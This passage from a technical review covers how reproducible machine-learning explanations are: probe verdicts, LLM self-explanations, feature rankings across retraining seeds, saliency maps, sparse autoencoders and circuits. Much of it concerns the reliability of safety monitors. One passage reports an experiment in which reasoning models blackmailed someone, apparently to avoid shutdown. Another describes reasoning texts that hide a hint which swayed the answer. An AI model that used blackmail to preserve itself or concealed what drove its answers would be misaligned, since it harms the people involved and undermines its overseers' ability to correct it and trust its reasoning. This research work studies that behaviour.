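Several results indicate that the changed text caused the changed verdicts, and that rounding had little direct effect on the probes. When the two runs had written the same tokens, between 0.12% and 0.15% of verdicts changed at each of the three generated positions, although the runs still rounded differently. At the 20th token, the texts had diverged in about a fifth of the comparisons, which accounted for about 96% of the changed verdicts. These examples were probably not just harder for the probes, because only 0.11% of their verdicts changed at the prompt, where both runs had the same text.

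The comparison between number formats supports the same conclusion. Changing the batch size gave the two runs different 20th tokens in 25% of cases in BF16 and 3.6% in FP16, which is more precise. But once the text had diverged, the verdict changed at similar rates, 13.2% in BF16 and 15.8% in FP16. In FP32, changing the batch size altered none of the generated tokens that Khatri compared and none of 201,960 verdicts.

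Rounding changes a probe's verdict less often than it changes the model's choice of token. Changing the batch size in BF16 changed 0.14% of the probe's verdicts at the prompt, compared with 2.1% of first tokens. The probe makes a yes-or-no decision, and most examples are far from its decision boundary, whereas near-ties between tokens are common.

Whether a review is positive depends only on the prompt, so the correct verdict stays the same when the generated text changes. But if a monitor checks the answer for harmful content, the correct verdict may change with the answer, so the 12.9% figure isn't an error rate for every kind of monitor.

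The tests were also easier than many real uses, with simple tasks, small batches and models of at most 8 billion parameters. Khatri expects safety monitors to be more sensitive, because they must classify harder cases with few false alarms. All the texts also came from greedy decoding. With ordinary random sampling, most pairs of runs would soon produce different texts, so the rates for diverged text are probably a better guide to such use than the 0.076% at the prompt.

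Khatri suggests that operators who can't use batch-invariant software could run the finished text through the model again with fixed settings before applying the probe. This makes the verdict on that text repeatable. An auditor would have to sample several answers and apply the probe to each to find out what verdicts the model's other possible answers would get.

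## Do a language model's explanations of itself stay the same?

A language model's explanation of its own answer is less repeatable than a probe's output, which is always the same for the same activations. The model generates its explanation by sampling tokens, just as it generated the answer. When someone asks for a diagnosis and a reason, random sampling therefore affects both.

Take the model that answers "flu" with probability 0.7 and "cold" with probability 0.3. Suppose its explanation mentions the patient's fever in 80% of the runs that answer "flu" and in 10% of those that answer "cold". The fever then appears in 59% of all explanations (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1). If an explanation scores 1 for mentioning the fever and 0 otherwise, the scores have a variance of 0.59 × 0.41 = 0.242. By the law of total variance, 0.103 of this comes from changes in the answer and 0.139 from sampling the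 explanation, so fixing the answer would remove only 43% of the variance. If two users both receive "flu", there is still a 32% chance that only one of their explanations mentions the fever (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

### Explaining afterwards and reasoning beforehand

The example assumes that the model answers first and explains afterwards, in which case the explanation can't influence the answer. Step-by-step reasoning comes before the answer, and the model uses it as input when generating the answer, so a random difference in the reasoning can change the answer too. Even then, the reasoning may be an incomplete account of the answer, because the prompt can also influence the answer in ways the reasoning doesn't mention.

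A model's reasoning text can be less informative than the short explanation it writes for the user. Mayne and colleagues gave observers one or the other from Qwen 3 models. The observers predicted the models' other answers better from the short explanations, although the reasoning was on average 5.4 times as long. One possible cause is that the models were told to name the important features only in the request for an explanation.

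### The same reasons in different words

How often explanations change depends on what counts as a change. "The client is close to retirement" and "age" may refer to the same reason, but they would count as different if only the wording were compared.

In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) asked models for a decision and the three factors that most influenced it. In one task, the model chose one of 13 financial advisors for a fictional client described by 18 features. In the other, it rated the risk of a prompt that contained three or four of eight kinds of risky text, such as profanity or a request for illegal advice. They tried 13 prompt styles, which varied in list format, tone and layout. Twelve let the model name the factors in its own words, and one made it choose from a fixed list.

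They then asked the same questions again and counted how many of the three ranking positions changed. The table compares the fixed list with a prompt that was otherwise the same.

| Task | Positions changed, own words | Positions changed, fixed names |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an advisor | 92.9% | 23.5% |
| Rating a prompt's risk | 85.8% | 24.0% |

Much of the apparent instability evidently came from differences in wording. A fixed list also limits which factors the model can choose, which may explain some of the improvement. The remaining 24% may still overstate the disagreement, because two factors that trade places count as two changes even though the list contains the same three factors. A single swap in about a third of the repeats would produce this figure.

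A repeatable ranking can still be wrong, so Pawar and colleagues also measured each factor's effect on the decision. They changed one factor, ran the model three times, and recorded how often the decision changed, which they call the factor's necessity. They then kept that factor, removed or masked the other changeable factors, and recorded how often the decision stayed the same, which they call its sufficiency. They tested five models at temperature zero, one of them at four levels of reasoning effort.

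The models' rankings agreed only moderately with these measurements. For the choice of advisor, the average rank correlation was 0.35 with both necessity and sufficiency. For the risk ratings, it was 0.43 with necessity and 0.58 with sufficiency. In 57.6% of the advisor cases, the model left out at least one factor with a higher necessity than the weakest factor it cited.

That last figure makes the explanations look worse than they are, because it compares the strongest of 15 omitted factors with the weakest of three cited ones. The three cited factors had an average necessity of 0.584, and the three strongest omitted factors averaged 0.561, so the two groups were about equally influential. The model's selection was much better than a random one, but it didn't identify the three most influential factors.

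The risk ratings show how a frequent explanation can mislead. When a prompt contained an attempt to bypass the model's safety rules, the models cited it more often than any other kind of risk. Yet harmful requests and requests for illegal advice influenced the ratings more. A reviewer who kept seeing the same reason could easily take the repetition as confirmation that it strongly influenced the ratings.

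Two explanations can rank the same factors differently and both be right. One might rank them by necessity (whether changing a factor would change the decision) and the other by sufficiency (whether the factor would be enough to support it). For the factors cited in the advisor task, these two rankings had a correlation of only 0.18 to 0.35.

### Three ways of asking for the same explanation

In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model decides whether two records, such as "Nikon D850" and "Nikon D750", describe the same thing. Using ten datasets, they asked Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B for a decision and a numerical importance score for each feature. One prompt only described the task, another also asked for step-by-step reasoning, and a third included ten solved examples with explanations.

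Kendall's correlation between the resulting rankings of the features was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. With six features, a correlation of 0.6 means that 3 of the 15 pairs have changed order, and 0 means that about half have.

Adding solved examples to the prompt is a harder test than rewording a question, because the examples show the model what a good explanation looks like. They may therefore change how it assigns the scores even if it reaches the decision in the same way. But the explanations also disagreed with each other when the prompt style stayed the same. The models scored whole fields, such as the product name, as well as the individual words in them. If both sets of scores described the same decision, a field's score should roughly follow from the scores of its words, but the correlation between them was often close to zero.

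All the experiments used temperature zero, and Teofili and colleagues report that their results varied by less than 5% over five repetitions. That figure describes averages over whole datasets. Individual explanations can differ greatly even when such averages are stable, as happened with LIME.

### When only the framing changes

Some self-explanations describe the model's supposed state, such as "I'm uncertain", instead of its reasons. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested whether such reports stay the same when the situation is unchanged. Four commercial models from 2025 had to submit data to a system that rejected every submission with a new error message. With every action, the model had to describe its state in a few words and rate its strain from 1 to 7.

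In one version, the models could use a tool described as relieving strain and returning the system to a neutral state. The tool only returned a message that the reset was complete. In another version, they had a tool that reported that the system was working normally. Each model was run ten times in each version, at temperature zero. The table shows the average change in the strain rating from the tool call to the next action.

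| Model | After the "relief" tool | After the neutral tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

All four models gave lower ratings after using the "relief" tool, by 1.17 points on average, although none of the study's 200 runs completed the task. The models chose when to use the tools, so they may have done so when their ratings were unusually high and about to fall anyway. To check this, the study compared the relief tool with a neutral one. The additional drop after the relief tool was clear for Claude and Gemini, borderline for Grok, and too small to distinguish from chance for GPT-5.1. The models' verbal descriptions of their state did not change significantly.

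The tool's description mattered more than the message it returned. When Szeider combined the original description with a more neutral message, the average reduction was 1.29 points, about the same as before.

A model told about a reset may have good reason to report a lower rating, so in a further version the models were told to base their ratings only on whether submissions were succeeding and to ignore any language about strain. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell significantly after they used the tool. Claude never used the tool in this version, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison.

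Szeider points out that the reports may still be faithful. The description could have changed something inside the model, which the rating then reflected, much as a sugar pill can reduce the pain that a patient feels. The experiment can't rule this out. Either way, the ratings are not good evidence of progress on the task, because they fell even though there was no progress.

### One reasoning text is one draw from many

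A reasoning text records one path to an answer. The reasoning texts in *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) averaged 4,208 tokens. Even if two runs had a 99% chance of choosing the same token at every step, they would match for the first 100 tokens only 37% of the time, and practically never to the end. Another run may take a different path to the same answer or reach a different answer. One text can't show which of its steps mattered, because it doesn't contain the other paths the model could have taken.

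Bogdan and colleagues generate those alternatives. To measure the importance of a sentence, they keep everything before it and proceed as follows.

1. They keep the sentence and let the model finish its reasoning 100 times, recording the final answers.
2. They remove the sentence and let the model continue from that point 100 times, so that it writes a new sentence in its place.
3. They discard the continuations in which the new sentence means nearly the same as the old one, as judged by an embedding model.
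4. They compare the two sets of answers.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

importance = Σ p(a) ln(p(a) / q(a))

Here p(a) is the share of runs that give answer a without the sentence, and q(a) is the share that give it with the sentence. Suppose the model answers "19" in 40% of runs and "20" in 60% without the sentence, and "19" in 90% and "20" in 10% with it. The importance is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1) = 0.75. If the sentence made no difference, the importance would be 0.

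In one example, the model had to say how many binary digits are needed for the base-16 number 66666. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 becomes 110, without a leading zero, and each of the other four becomes 0110. The model's reasoning started towards 20, the result of counting four binary digits for every 6. The share of correct answers fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply in sentence 13, where the model began to convert the number to decimal.

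An older method stops the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately. This misses the role of sentence 13, because at that point the model has only started the calculation and hasn't found the result. With the resampling method, sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step were generally more important than those that did calculations.

The evidence comes from 20 reasoning texts that one model with 14 billion parameters wrote for ten mathematics problems, which it solved 25 to 75% of the time. Problems of this difficulty were necessary because no sentence can change the answer much if the model is almost always right, but decisive sentences may be rarer in ordinary use. Resampling also takes a lot of computation, but *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* reports that probes on the model's activations can predict which sentences are important with much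 less computation.

Removing a sentence doesn't always remove its idea, because the model may express the same idea later. Macar and colleagues therefore keep resampling until the idea no longer appears anywhere. They applied this to a fictional scenario in which four reasoning models blackmailed someone, apparently to avoid being shut down. Statements that the model's own survival came first were easy to eliminate, and removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Removing sentences that set out a plan had more effect.

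The motive stated in the reasoning therefore had little effect on the decision. However, the threat to the model was still in the prompt, and it could have influenced the plan without the model ever writing about survival.

A model's reasoning text can also omit something that influenced its answer. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues told a model that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer, and selected 40 reasoning texts that ended in this answer but never mentioned the professor. They then gave the model the same question without the hint, added the first part of one of these texts, and let it finish. The more of the text they included, the more often the model gave the professor's answer. The increase was usually gradual. This suggests that the hint had slightly biased many steps, so a reader looking for one false statement in such a text might not find it.

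### Do tests of faithfulness assume too much?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that faithfulness tests that alter the input are unsuitable for self-explanations, because they rest on assumptions that language models violate.

The same model can give different answers to the same input, so a difference between two answers may be due to chance. This complicates the assumption that equal predictions indicate equal reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg described another assumption, which links similar inputs, similar decisions and similar reasoning. It is hard to apply because prompt sensitivity makes it unclear which inputs count as similar, and even asking for an explanation can change the answer.

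These tests also assume that each part of the input contributes separately. An explanation may be true even if the answer stays the same after a test removes the words it cites. Without those words, the model may answer from general knowledge instead. The unnatural wording of the shortened text may also affect the answer.

The first two objections apply mainly to tests that run each input only once. Running an input several times, or rewording it without changing its meaning, can show how much the answers vary when the meaning stays the same. Pawar and colleagues did part of this by running each altered input three times, but their scores do not subtract the changes that would occur without any alteration.

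Repeating a test doesn't correct errors caused by unnatural inputs. Macar and colleagues found that sentences written by people or copied from other texts had little effect when inserted into a model's reasoning, while sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects. Researchers who use artificial edits may therefore wrongly conclude that a stated reason doesn't matter.

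Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that explanations also be judged by whether they help people make decisions. For example, a doctor could examine a self-explanation as an argument, without assuming that it describes how the model reached its answer. But the researchers accept that it isn't safe to act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still requires some test of faithfulness.

### Predicting what the model will do

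The experiment by Mayne and colleagues, in which observers predicted a model's answers with and without its explanations, avoids some of these problems. In most of the datasets, the explained case and the case to predict were real records that differed in at most two features, so the test needed neither deleted words nor artificial text. The score is the share of the observers' errors that the explanation removed:

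(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

They also measured how far randomness limits this score. For two models, they sampled many answers to every question and calculated the accuracy of an ideal observer who always predicts the model's most common answer. The last column of the table shows their results converted into accuracies.

| Model | Without explanation | With explanation | Ideal observer |
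|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 93.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 97.4% |

For Qwen3-32B, the explanations removed 36% of the errors, and another 22% were unavoidable because of randomness in the answers. The remaining 42% must come from the explanations or from how the observers used them. Randomness therefore weakens the test but doesn't make it meaningless. Changing the model's role in the prompt on three datasets, for example from a general assistant to a doctor or a specialist, had no significant effect on the score. The score is again an average, so individual explanations may have changed.

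Mayne and colleagues add that a perfectly faithful explanation would mention that the model might answer differently next time, but they never saw an explanation that did.

The results are weaker evidence that the models have access to their own reasons. When the observers instead received an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, that explanation removed 28 to 33% of the errors, depending on the model family. The original model's own explanation removed only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more. So most of the benefit comes from information that another capable model could supply, such as which symptoms usually matter for heart disease.

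Some explanations were misleading. In a dilemma about a self-driving car, GPT-5.2 chose to let the car continue and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that the numbers were equal and that it preferred not to intervene. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve and kill the four men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly, so agreement between two models' explanations doesn't guarantee that they are true.

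The observers in this experiment were all language models, and people may benefit less. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested both people and language models on yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker language model's predictions by about 30 percentage points and that of a stronger one's by about 15. Reasoning given before the answer helped about as much as explanations given after it. The language models could decline to make a prediction, so some of this gain may come from their declining less often.

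The accuracy of 28 human participants rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With about 700 predictions in each condition, this difference could easily be due to chance. But their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Participants sometimes switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail in the explanation. The human and language-model observers agreed on only about 60% of predictions, so language models are poor substitutes for people in such tests.

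Another way to check a self-explanation is to ask the model for a small edit to the input that would change its answer, and then try the edit. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, did this with ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, on film reviews and on pairs of sentences that might or might not follow from each other. The share of edits that changed the model's answer rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, and the correlation between size and success was 0.87.

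This increase can't continue indefinitely, because the success rate can't exceed 100%. Mayne and colleagues found a similar but more limited trend. The share of errors removed rose from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36% for the largest, but it had no clear relationship with size among commercial models. For instance, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28%, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 34%.

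Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the model to identify the decisive words before making the edit. The edits became smaller and more closely matched the words that people had marked as important. But they changed the model's answer less often, so the prompt made the explanations less faithful even though they looked more reasonable.

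## Does training again with a new random seed change the explanation?

Organisations retrain their models regularly, for example when new data arrive. Even if the data stay the same, a new random seed gives a different model, which may predict just as well but rely on different features.

### Equal predictions from different features

Suppose a lender's model predicts a repayment score from income (x₁) and the debt-to-income ratio (x₂), with the ratio's sign reversed so that a higher value is better. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) puts the correlation between the two at about 0.7 to 0.85 in absolute value in lending data. In this example, the correlation is 0.85 and both features have a variance of one. The true score is x₁ + x₂ plus noise, and the model is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

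Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the squared error. In this example, the error in the sum w₁ + w₂ shrinks at a rate proportional to 1 + 0.85 = 1.85. The difference w₁ − w₂, which should be zero, shrinks at a rate proportional to only 1 − 0.85 = 0.15, because the two features are usually so similar that the data provide little evidence about which should get more weight. By the time training has removed 99% of the error in the sum, 69% of the initial difference remains.

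Training from the weights (0.3, −0.1) reaches (1.13, 0.85), and training from (−0.1, 0.3) reaches (0.85, 1.13). Each model's squared error is only 0.006 above the minimum, less than 0.2% of the variance of x₁ + x₂. But income has the larger gradient in one model and the debt ratio in the other. Much longer training would bring both models to (1, 1). A real neural network has many solutions of similar quality, so longer training may not remove the difference.

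The order of the data has a similar effect. Each small batch of examples moves the weights in a slightly different direction, and later batches correct these differences only slowly.

Subsampling matters most for gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Many programs train each tree on a random subset of the records. If income happens to predict slightly better than the debt ratio in the first subset, the first tree splits on income. This split also accounts for most of what the debt ratio could have explained, so later trees are less likely to use the debt ratio.

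When Caraker and colleagues turned off the random sampling of records and features in XGBoost, a gradient boosting program, all 50 seeds gave identical rankings. The rankings varied again when each model received a different 80% of the records, even with a fixed seed.

### Why no single ranking fits every model

Caraker and colleagues prove that a ranking of features can't have all three of these properties:

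- It is faithful: if a model attributes more to one feature than to another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- It is stable: the ranking is the same for every retrained model.
- It is complete: there are no ties.

"Faithful" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in the literature. It requires the ranking to agree with each model's attributions, whether or not those attributions correctly describe how the model works.

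The proof assumes only that income receives a larger attribution than the debt ratio in some model f, and a smaller one in another model g.

1. Suppose a ranking has all three properties. It has no ties, so it puts either income or the debt ratio higher. Take the case where income is higher.
2. The ranking is the same for every model, so it also puts income higher for g.
3. But g attributes more to the debt ratio, so a ranking that is faithful to g must put the debt ratio higher. This is a contradiction.
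4. If the ranking puts the debt ratio higher instead, the same argument with f gives a contradiction.

The proof doesn't involve accuracy, but the result would matter little if f or g predicted badly. Caraker and colleagues therefore add an argument from symmetry. If swapping the two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, then swapping their roles in a model gives a second model with the same accuracy and the opposite ranking. If the training procedure also treats the two features alike, each ranking occurs half the time.

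The theorem nearly restates its assumption, since one fixed order can't match two models that disagree about the order. It would apply even if only one retrained model in a thousand reversed the order, so its practical importance depends on how often that happens, which has to be measured.

How often retraining reverses the importance order of two correlated features varies widely. Caraker and colleagues write that income and the debt ratio can each come first in roughly half of retrained models. But in their test on artificial credit data, the order flipped only 8% of the time, despite a correlation of 0.99. In a well-known breast cancer dataset, "worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped 48% of the time, close to the maximum of 50%. In data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, none of the correlated pairs was unstable, because one feature in each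 pair was clearly more important. Frequent reversals therefore need both a high correlation and similar importance.

### Numerical bounds and their assumptions

The same paper also predicts how unequal the attributions of two correlated features will be. For gradient boosting, it assumes that a feature's attribution is proportional to the number of splits that use it. It also assumes that once the model has used one feature, only a fraction 1 − ρ² of the other's signal remains, where ρ is their correlation. The feature that the model happens to use first then receives

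1 / (1 − ρ²)

times the attribution of the other. The table compares this prediction with the ratio of split counts in XGBoost models with trees of different depths.

| Correlation | Predicted ratio | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 |

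At high correlations, the formula greatly overestimates the inequality. A corrected version with a fitted constant works well for trees of depth 1, but at depth 3 the measured ratio barely depends on the correlation.

Caraker and colleagues verified their proofs with Lean, a program that checks every logical step. The check confirms that the impossibility theorem needs no assumption beyond the two opposite rankings, and that the bounds follow from the additional assumptions. It can't establish whether real training satisfies the additional assumptions, and the table shows that training often doesn't.

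### How common are unstable rankings?

To find out how often feature rankings change in practice, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the seed. They called a dataset unstable if more than 10% of its models ranked at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 in that pair's less common order. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

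The paper's introduction describes this result as the most important feature changing in 68% of datasets, but the survey didn't test whether the most important feature changed. A dataset counted if it had at least one unstable pair of features, even if neither feature was important, and datasets with more features have more pairs that could meet this criterion.

Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models will often miss a pair whose true rate is just above the 10% threshold. But the true share could also be lower than 68%, because a pair whose true rate is below the threshold can exceed it by chance in a sample of 20 models. They calculate that a pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of doing so. If the pairs were independent, a dataset with 20 such pairs would have a 79% chance of counting as unstable.

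A simulation of loan decisions is more informative about individual people. It used 25 models and several correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. For 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason given for refusal would have depended on which model the lender used. Retraining would affect these applicants' explanations, whereas Alice's changed even though her model stayed the same.

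Variation between models can be much larger than the sampling error of the explanation method. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 neural networks on the breast cancer data, explained them with KernelSHAP, and found that 380 of the 435 feature pairs were unstable. When they instead explained one network 20 times with different background records, only 47 pairs were unstable. Hwang and colleagues found on larger datasets that sampling error can also be larger than the variation between models.

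### Accuracy is a poor guide to stability

Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, tested whether accurate models also have stable explanations. They used public tabular datasets and 14 ways of measuring feature importance, including lasso coefficients, random forests, integrated gradients and Shapley values. They repeatedly divided each dataset at random into training and test records, trained a new model each time, and compared the resulting lists of important features. For methods that explain single predictions, they added up the attributions over all the training records.

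The explanations were often unstable, and noticeably less stable than the predictions. No method was consistently the most stable, and a model's accuracy was not associated with the stability of its explanation. The lending example shows how this can happen. Its two models have exactly the same squared error, so a test of accuracy can't distinguish them.

Gan and colleagues changed the training data as well as any random choices in training, so their results don't isolate the effect of the seed. For XGBoost on the breast cancer data, 162 of the 435 feature pairs were unstable when each seed came with a new split of the data, compared with 102 when every seed used the same training and test records.

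### Averaging over retrained models

Under the theorem, a lender has two main options. It can give each model its own ranking and accept that the ranking may change after retraining, or it can use one ranking for all models and allow ties. Caraker and colleagues recommend the shared ranking. Their method, DASH, trains M models with different seeds, computes each feature's average absolute SHAP value in every model, and averages those values across the models.

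Let Δ be the true gap between two features' average attributions, and σ the standard deviation of the difference between their attributions from one model to another. The same calculation as for patient A's random orders then gives the number of models needed to put the features in the wrong order at most 5% of the time:

M ≥ 1.645² × σ²/Δ² = 2.71 × σ²/Δ²

If the gap is half the standard deviation, the formula gives 2.71 × 4 = 10.8, which rounds up to 11 models. For worst perimeter and worst area, the gap is only about 0.15 standard deviations, so the formula gives about 120 models.

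Users don't know Δ and σ in advance, and Caraker and colleagues suggest estimating them from five models. With five models, the estimate of Δ has a standard error of 0.45σ, almost as large as the gap in the 11-model example. Users would calculate that they need 4 models if the estimate were one standard error too high, and almost 1,000 if it were one standard error too low.

If the true gap between two features is zero, averaging over more models can't stabilise their order. The average difference shrinks as the number of models grows, but it is still equally likely to be positive or negative. The method therefore also needs a rule for declaring ties. Caraker and colleagues treat two features as tied if their average difference is less than 1.96 standard errors.

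This rule is stricter than the formula for M. With 11 models and a gap of half a standard deviation, the average difference is typically about 1.66 standard errors, so roughly 60% of cases would count as ties. Detecting that gap 80% of the time would take about 32 models.

The reported experiments make averaging look somewhat better than it is. For worst perimeter and worst area, the flip rate was 45% with one model, 45% with an average of ten, 30% with 25 and zero with 50. But the experiment had only 50 models, so there was probably only one possible average of 50 and no other to compare it with. According to the formula, independent averages of 50 models would still put this pair in the wrong order about 14% of the time.

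An averaged explanation also describes a group of models, not the single model that made the decision. If the deployed model relies mainly on income, a refused applicant who wants to change its decision needs to know that, even if the next version will rely more on the debt ratio. Caraker and colleagues accept that someone debugging a deployed model needs that model's attributions, with a warning about instability. The average is more useful for learning which features matter in general or choosing what to measure in a later study.

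### Initialisation noise in saliency maps

Image classifiers have the same problem, with neighbouring pixels and overlapping visual cues in place of income and debt. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) trained 30 copies each of several networks from different random starting weights. The 30 copies of ResNet18 had accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1% on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet categories.

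For each image, they computed the average saliency map μ and the standard deviation σ of each pixel across the copies. The signal-to-noise ratio is

‖μ‖₂ / ‖σ‖₂

A value below one means that the differences between networks are larger than what the networks have in common. The table shows the averages for Imagenette.

| Method | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.58 |
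| SmoothGrad | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| SHAP | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 2.36 | 3.17 |

Only Grad-CAM's coarse heat maps scored above one, and some of that advantage may come from the measure. Grad-CAM maps normally have no negative values, so they can't cancel when averaged. Even unrelated maps with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 would score 1.73. Positive and negative gradients do cancel, so unrelated gradient maps would score close to zero. Woerl and colleagues also tested four images with a second measure, structural similarity, and got a similar ranking of the methods, although LIME did worse.

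The low scores for SHAP may partly reflect its re-run variance, which the experiment did not measure separately.

Fixing the initial weights isn't enough to make saliency maps agree. When all the ResNet18 copies started from the same weights and only the other random choices in training differed, such as the composition of the batches, the ratio for gradients rose from 0.69 to 0.83. If the average map stayed about equally strong, roughly 70% of the variance remained.

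In smaller networks trained on pictures of clothing, wider layers reduced the training noise, while extra layers and nonlinear units increased it. Linear networks with a single best solution had by far the least noise. This fits the idea that training noise matters most when many solutions work about equally well.

Averaging the maps from n networks also helps here, because it reduces the noise by a factor of √n. Using 30 networks improves the signal-to-noise ratio about 5.5 times, and using 50 improves it about 7 times. For SHAP on ResNet18, 30 networks would raise the ratio from 0.39 to about 2.1. Woerl and colleagues stress that each map may correctly describe its own network, but they warn against using one map to learn about the world, for example to find out which features of a tissue sample predict how a tumour will grow.

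### Sparse autoencoders

Some tools for explaining a model's internals must be trained themselves, so their results can depend on a seed even if the model never changes. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of directions from a large dictionary, using only a few at a time:

h ≈ z₁e₁ + z₂e₂ + … + b

Here h is the list of activations, each eᵢ is a direction, b is a constant, and most of the numbers zᵢ are zero. The entries of the dictionary are called latents. Researchers examine the texts that activate a latent and give it a label, such as "percent symbols". Many hoped that this would reveal the concepts a model really uses.

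Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, but with different starting weights. Each latent has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which is its direction eᵢ. They paired the latents of two autoencoders one to one to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

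Two autoencoders for Pythia 160M, a small language model, had about 33,000 latents each and shared only 42% of them. Two for Llama 3 8B had 131,000 latents each and shared 30%. Among nine autoencoders for Pythia 160M, about 35% of one autoencoder's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of these unshared latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. So a convincing label isn't evidence that another training run would produce the same latent. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the concepts a model uses.

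A much larger experiment had more favourable results. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an older language model, and counted how often each latent reappeared. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

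Removing the unstable latents damaged the model's predictions and the reconstruction of its activations far less than removing stable ones did, even when four times as many were removed to make up for their being active less often. The unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatically written labels, compared with 11% for stable latents.

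Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable latents are different descriptions of the same region of the activation space. Similarly, three perpendicular axes can describe any point in a room, and so can the same axes after a rotation. If one rotated axis lies at equal angles to the three original axes, its cosine similarity with each is only 0.58, so it would match none of them. In the experiment, the region spanned by one autoencoder's unstable latents also fitted the unstable latents of the others well. However, the effective dimension of this region is about 60% of the dimension of the whole activation space, so some overlap is to be expected.

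With more training, the share of unstable latents fell at first, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The choice of autoencoder made a bigger difference. An older type had almost no unstable latents but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the latents of several autoencoders, removed duplicates and built a new dictionary from the latents that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder. The method resembles averaging over retrained models, except that it discards the latents that don't recur.

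The amount of training data also affects which latents an autoencoder learns. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. For one type of autoencoder on the model Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that closely matched the 500-million-token version was 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Yet the autoencoders trained on less data reconstructed the activations nearly as well. As with accuracy and feature rankings, good overall performance is weak evidence that the individual parts are reproducible.

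That experiment varied the amount of data, not the seed. In two of the three published examples, the matching latents have the same position in both dictionaries, so the runs may have shared their starting weights. With different seeds, the agreement might have been even lower.

### Circuits

Circuit discovery is the search for the small part of a network that produces a particular behaviour. To measure how much a component matters, researchers run the model on a prompt and on an altered version of it, copy the component's activation from one run into the other, and record how much the output changes. They average this effect over many prompts and keep the components or connections with the largest effects as the circuit. Testing every connection this way takes many runs, so faster methods such as edge attribution patching use gradients to estimate all the effects at once.

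Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that even the exact effect of a component varies greatly from one input to another. The fast methods add estimation error, and choosing a circuit from the averages makes the result more fragile. Small changes to the input data or the method's settings led to very different circuits. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) studies the same problem.

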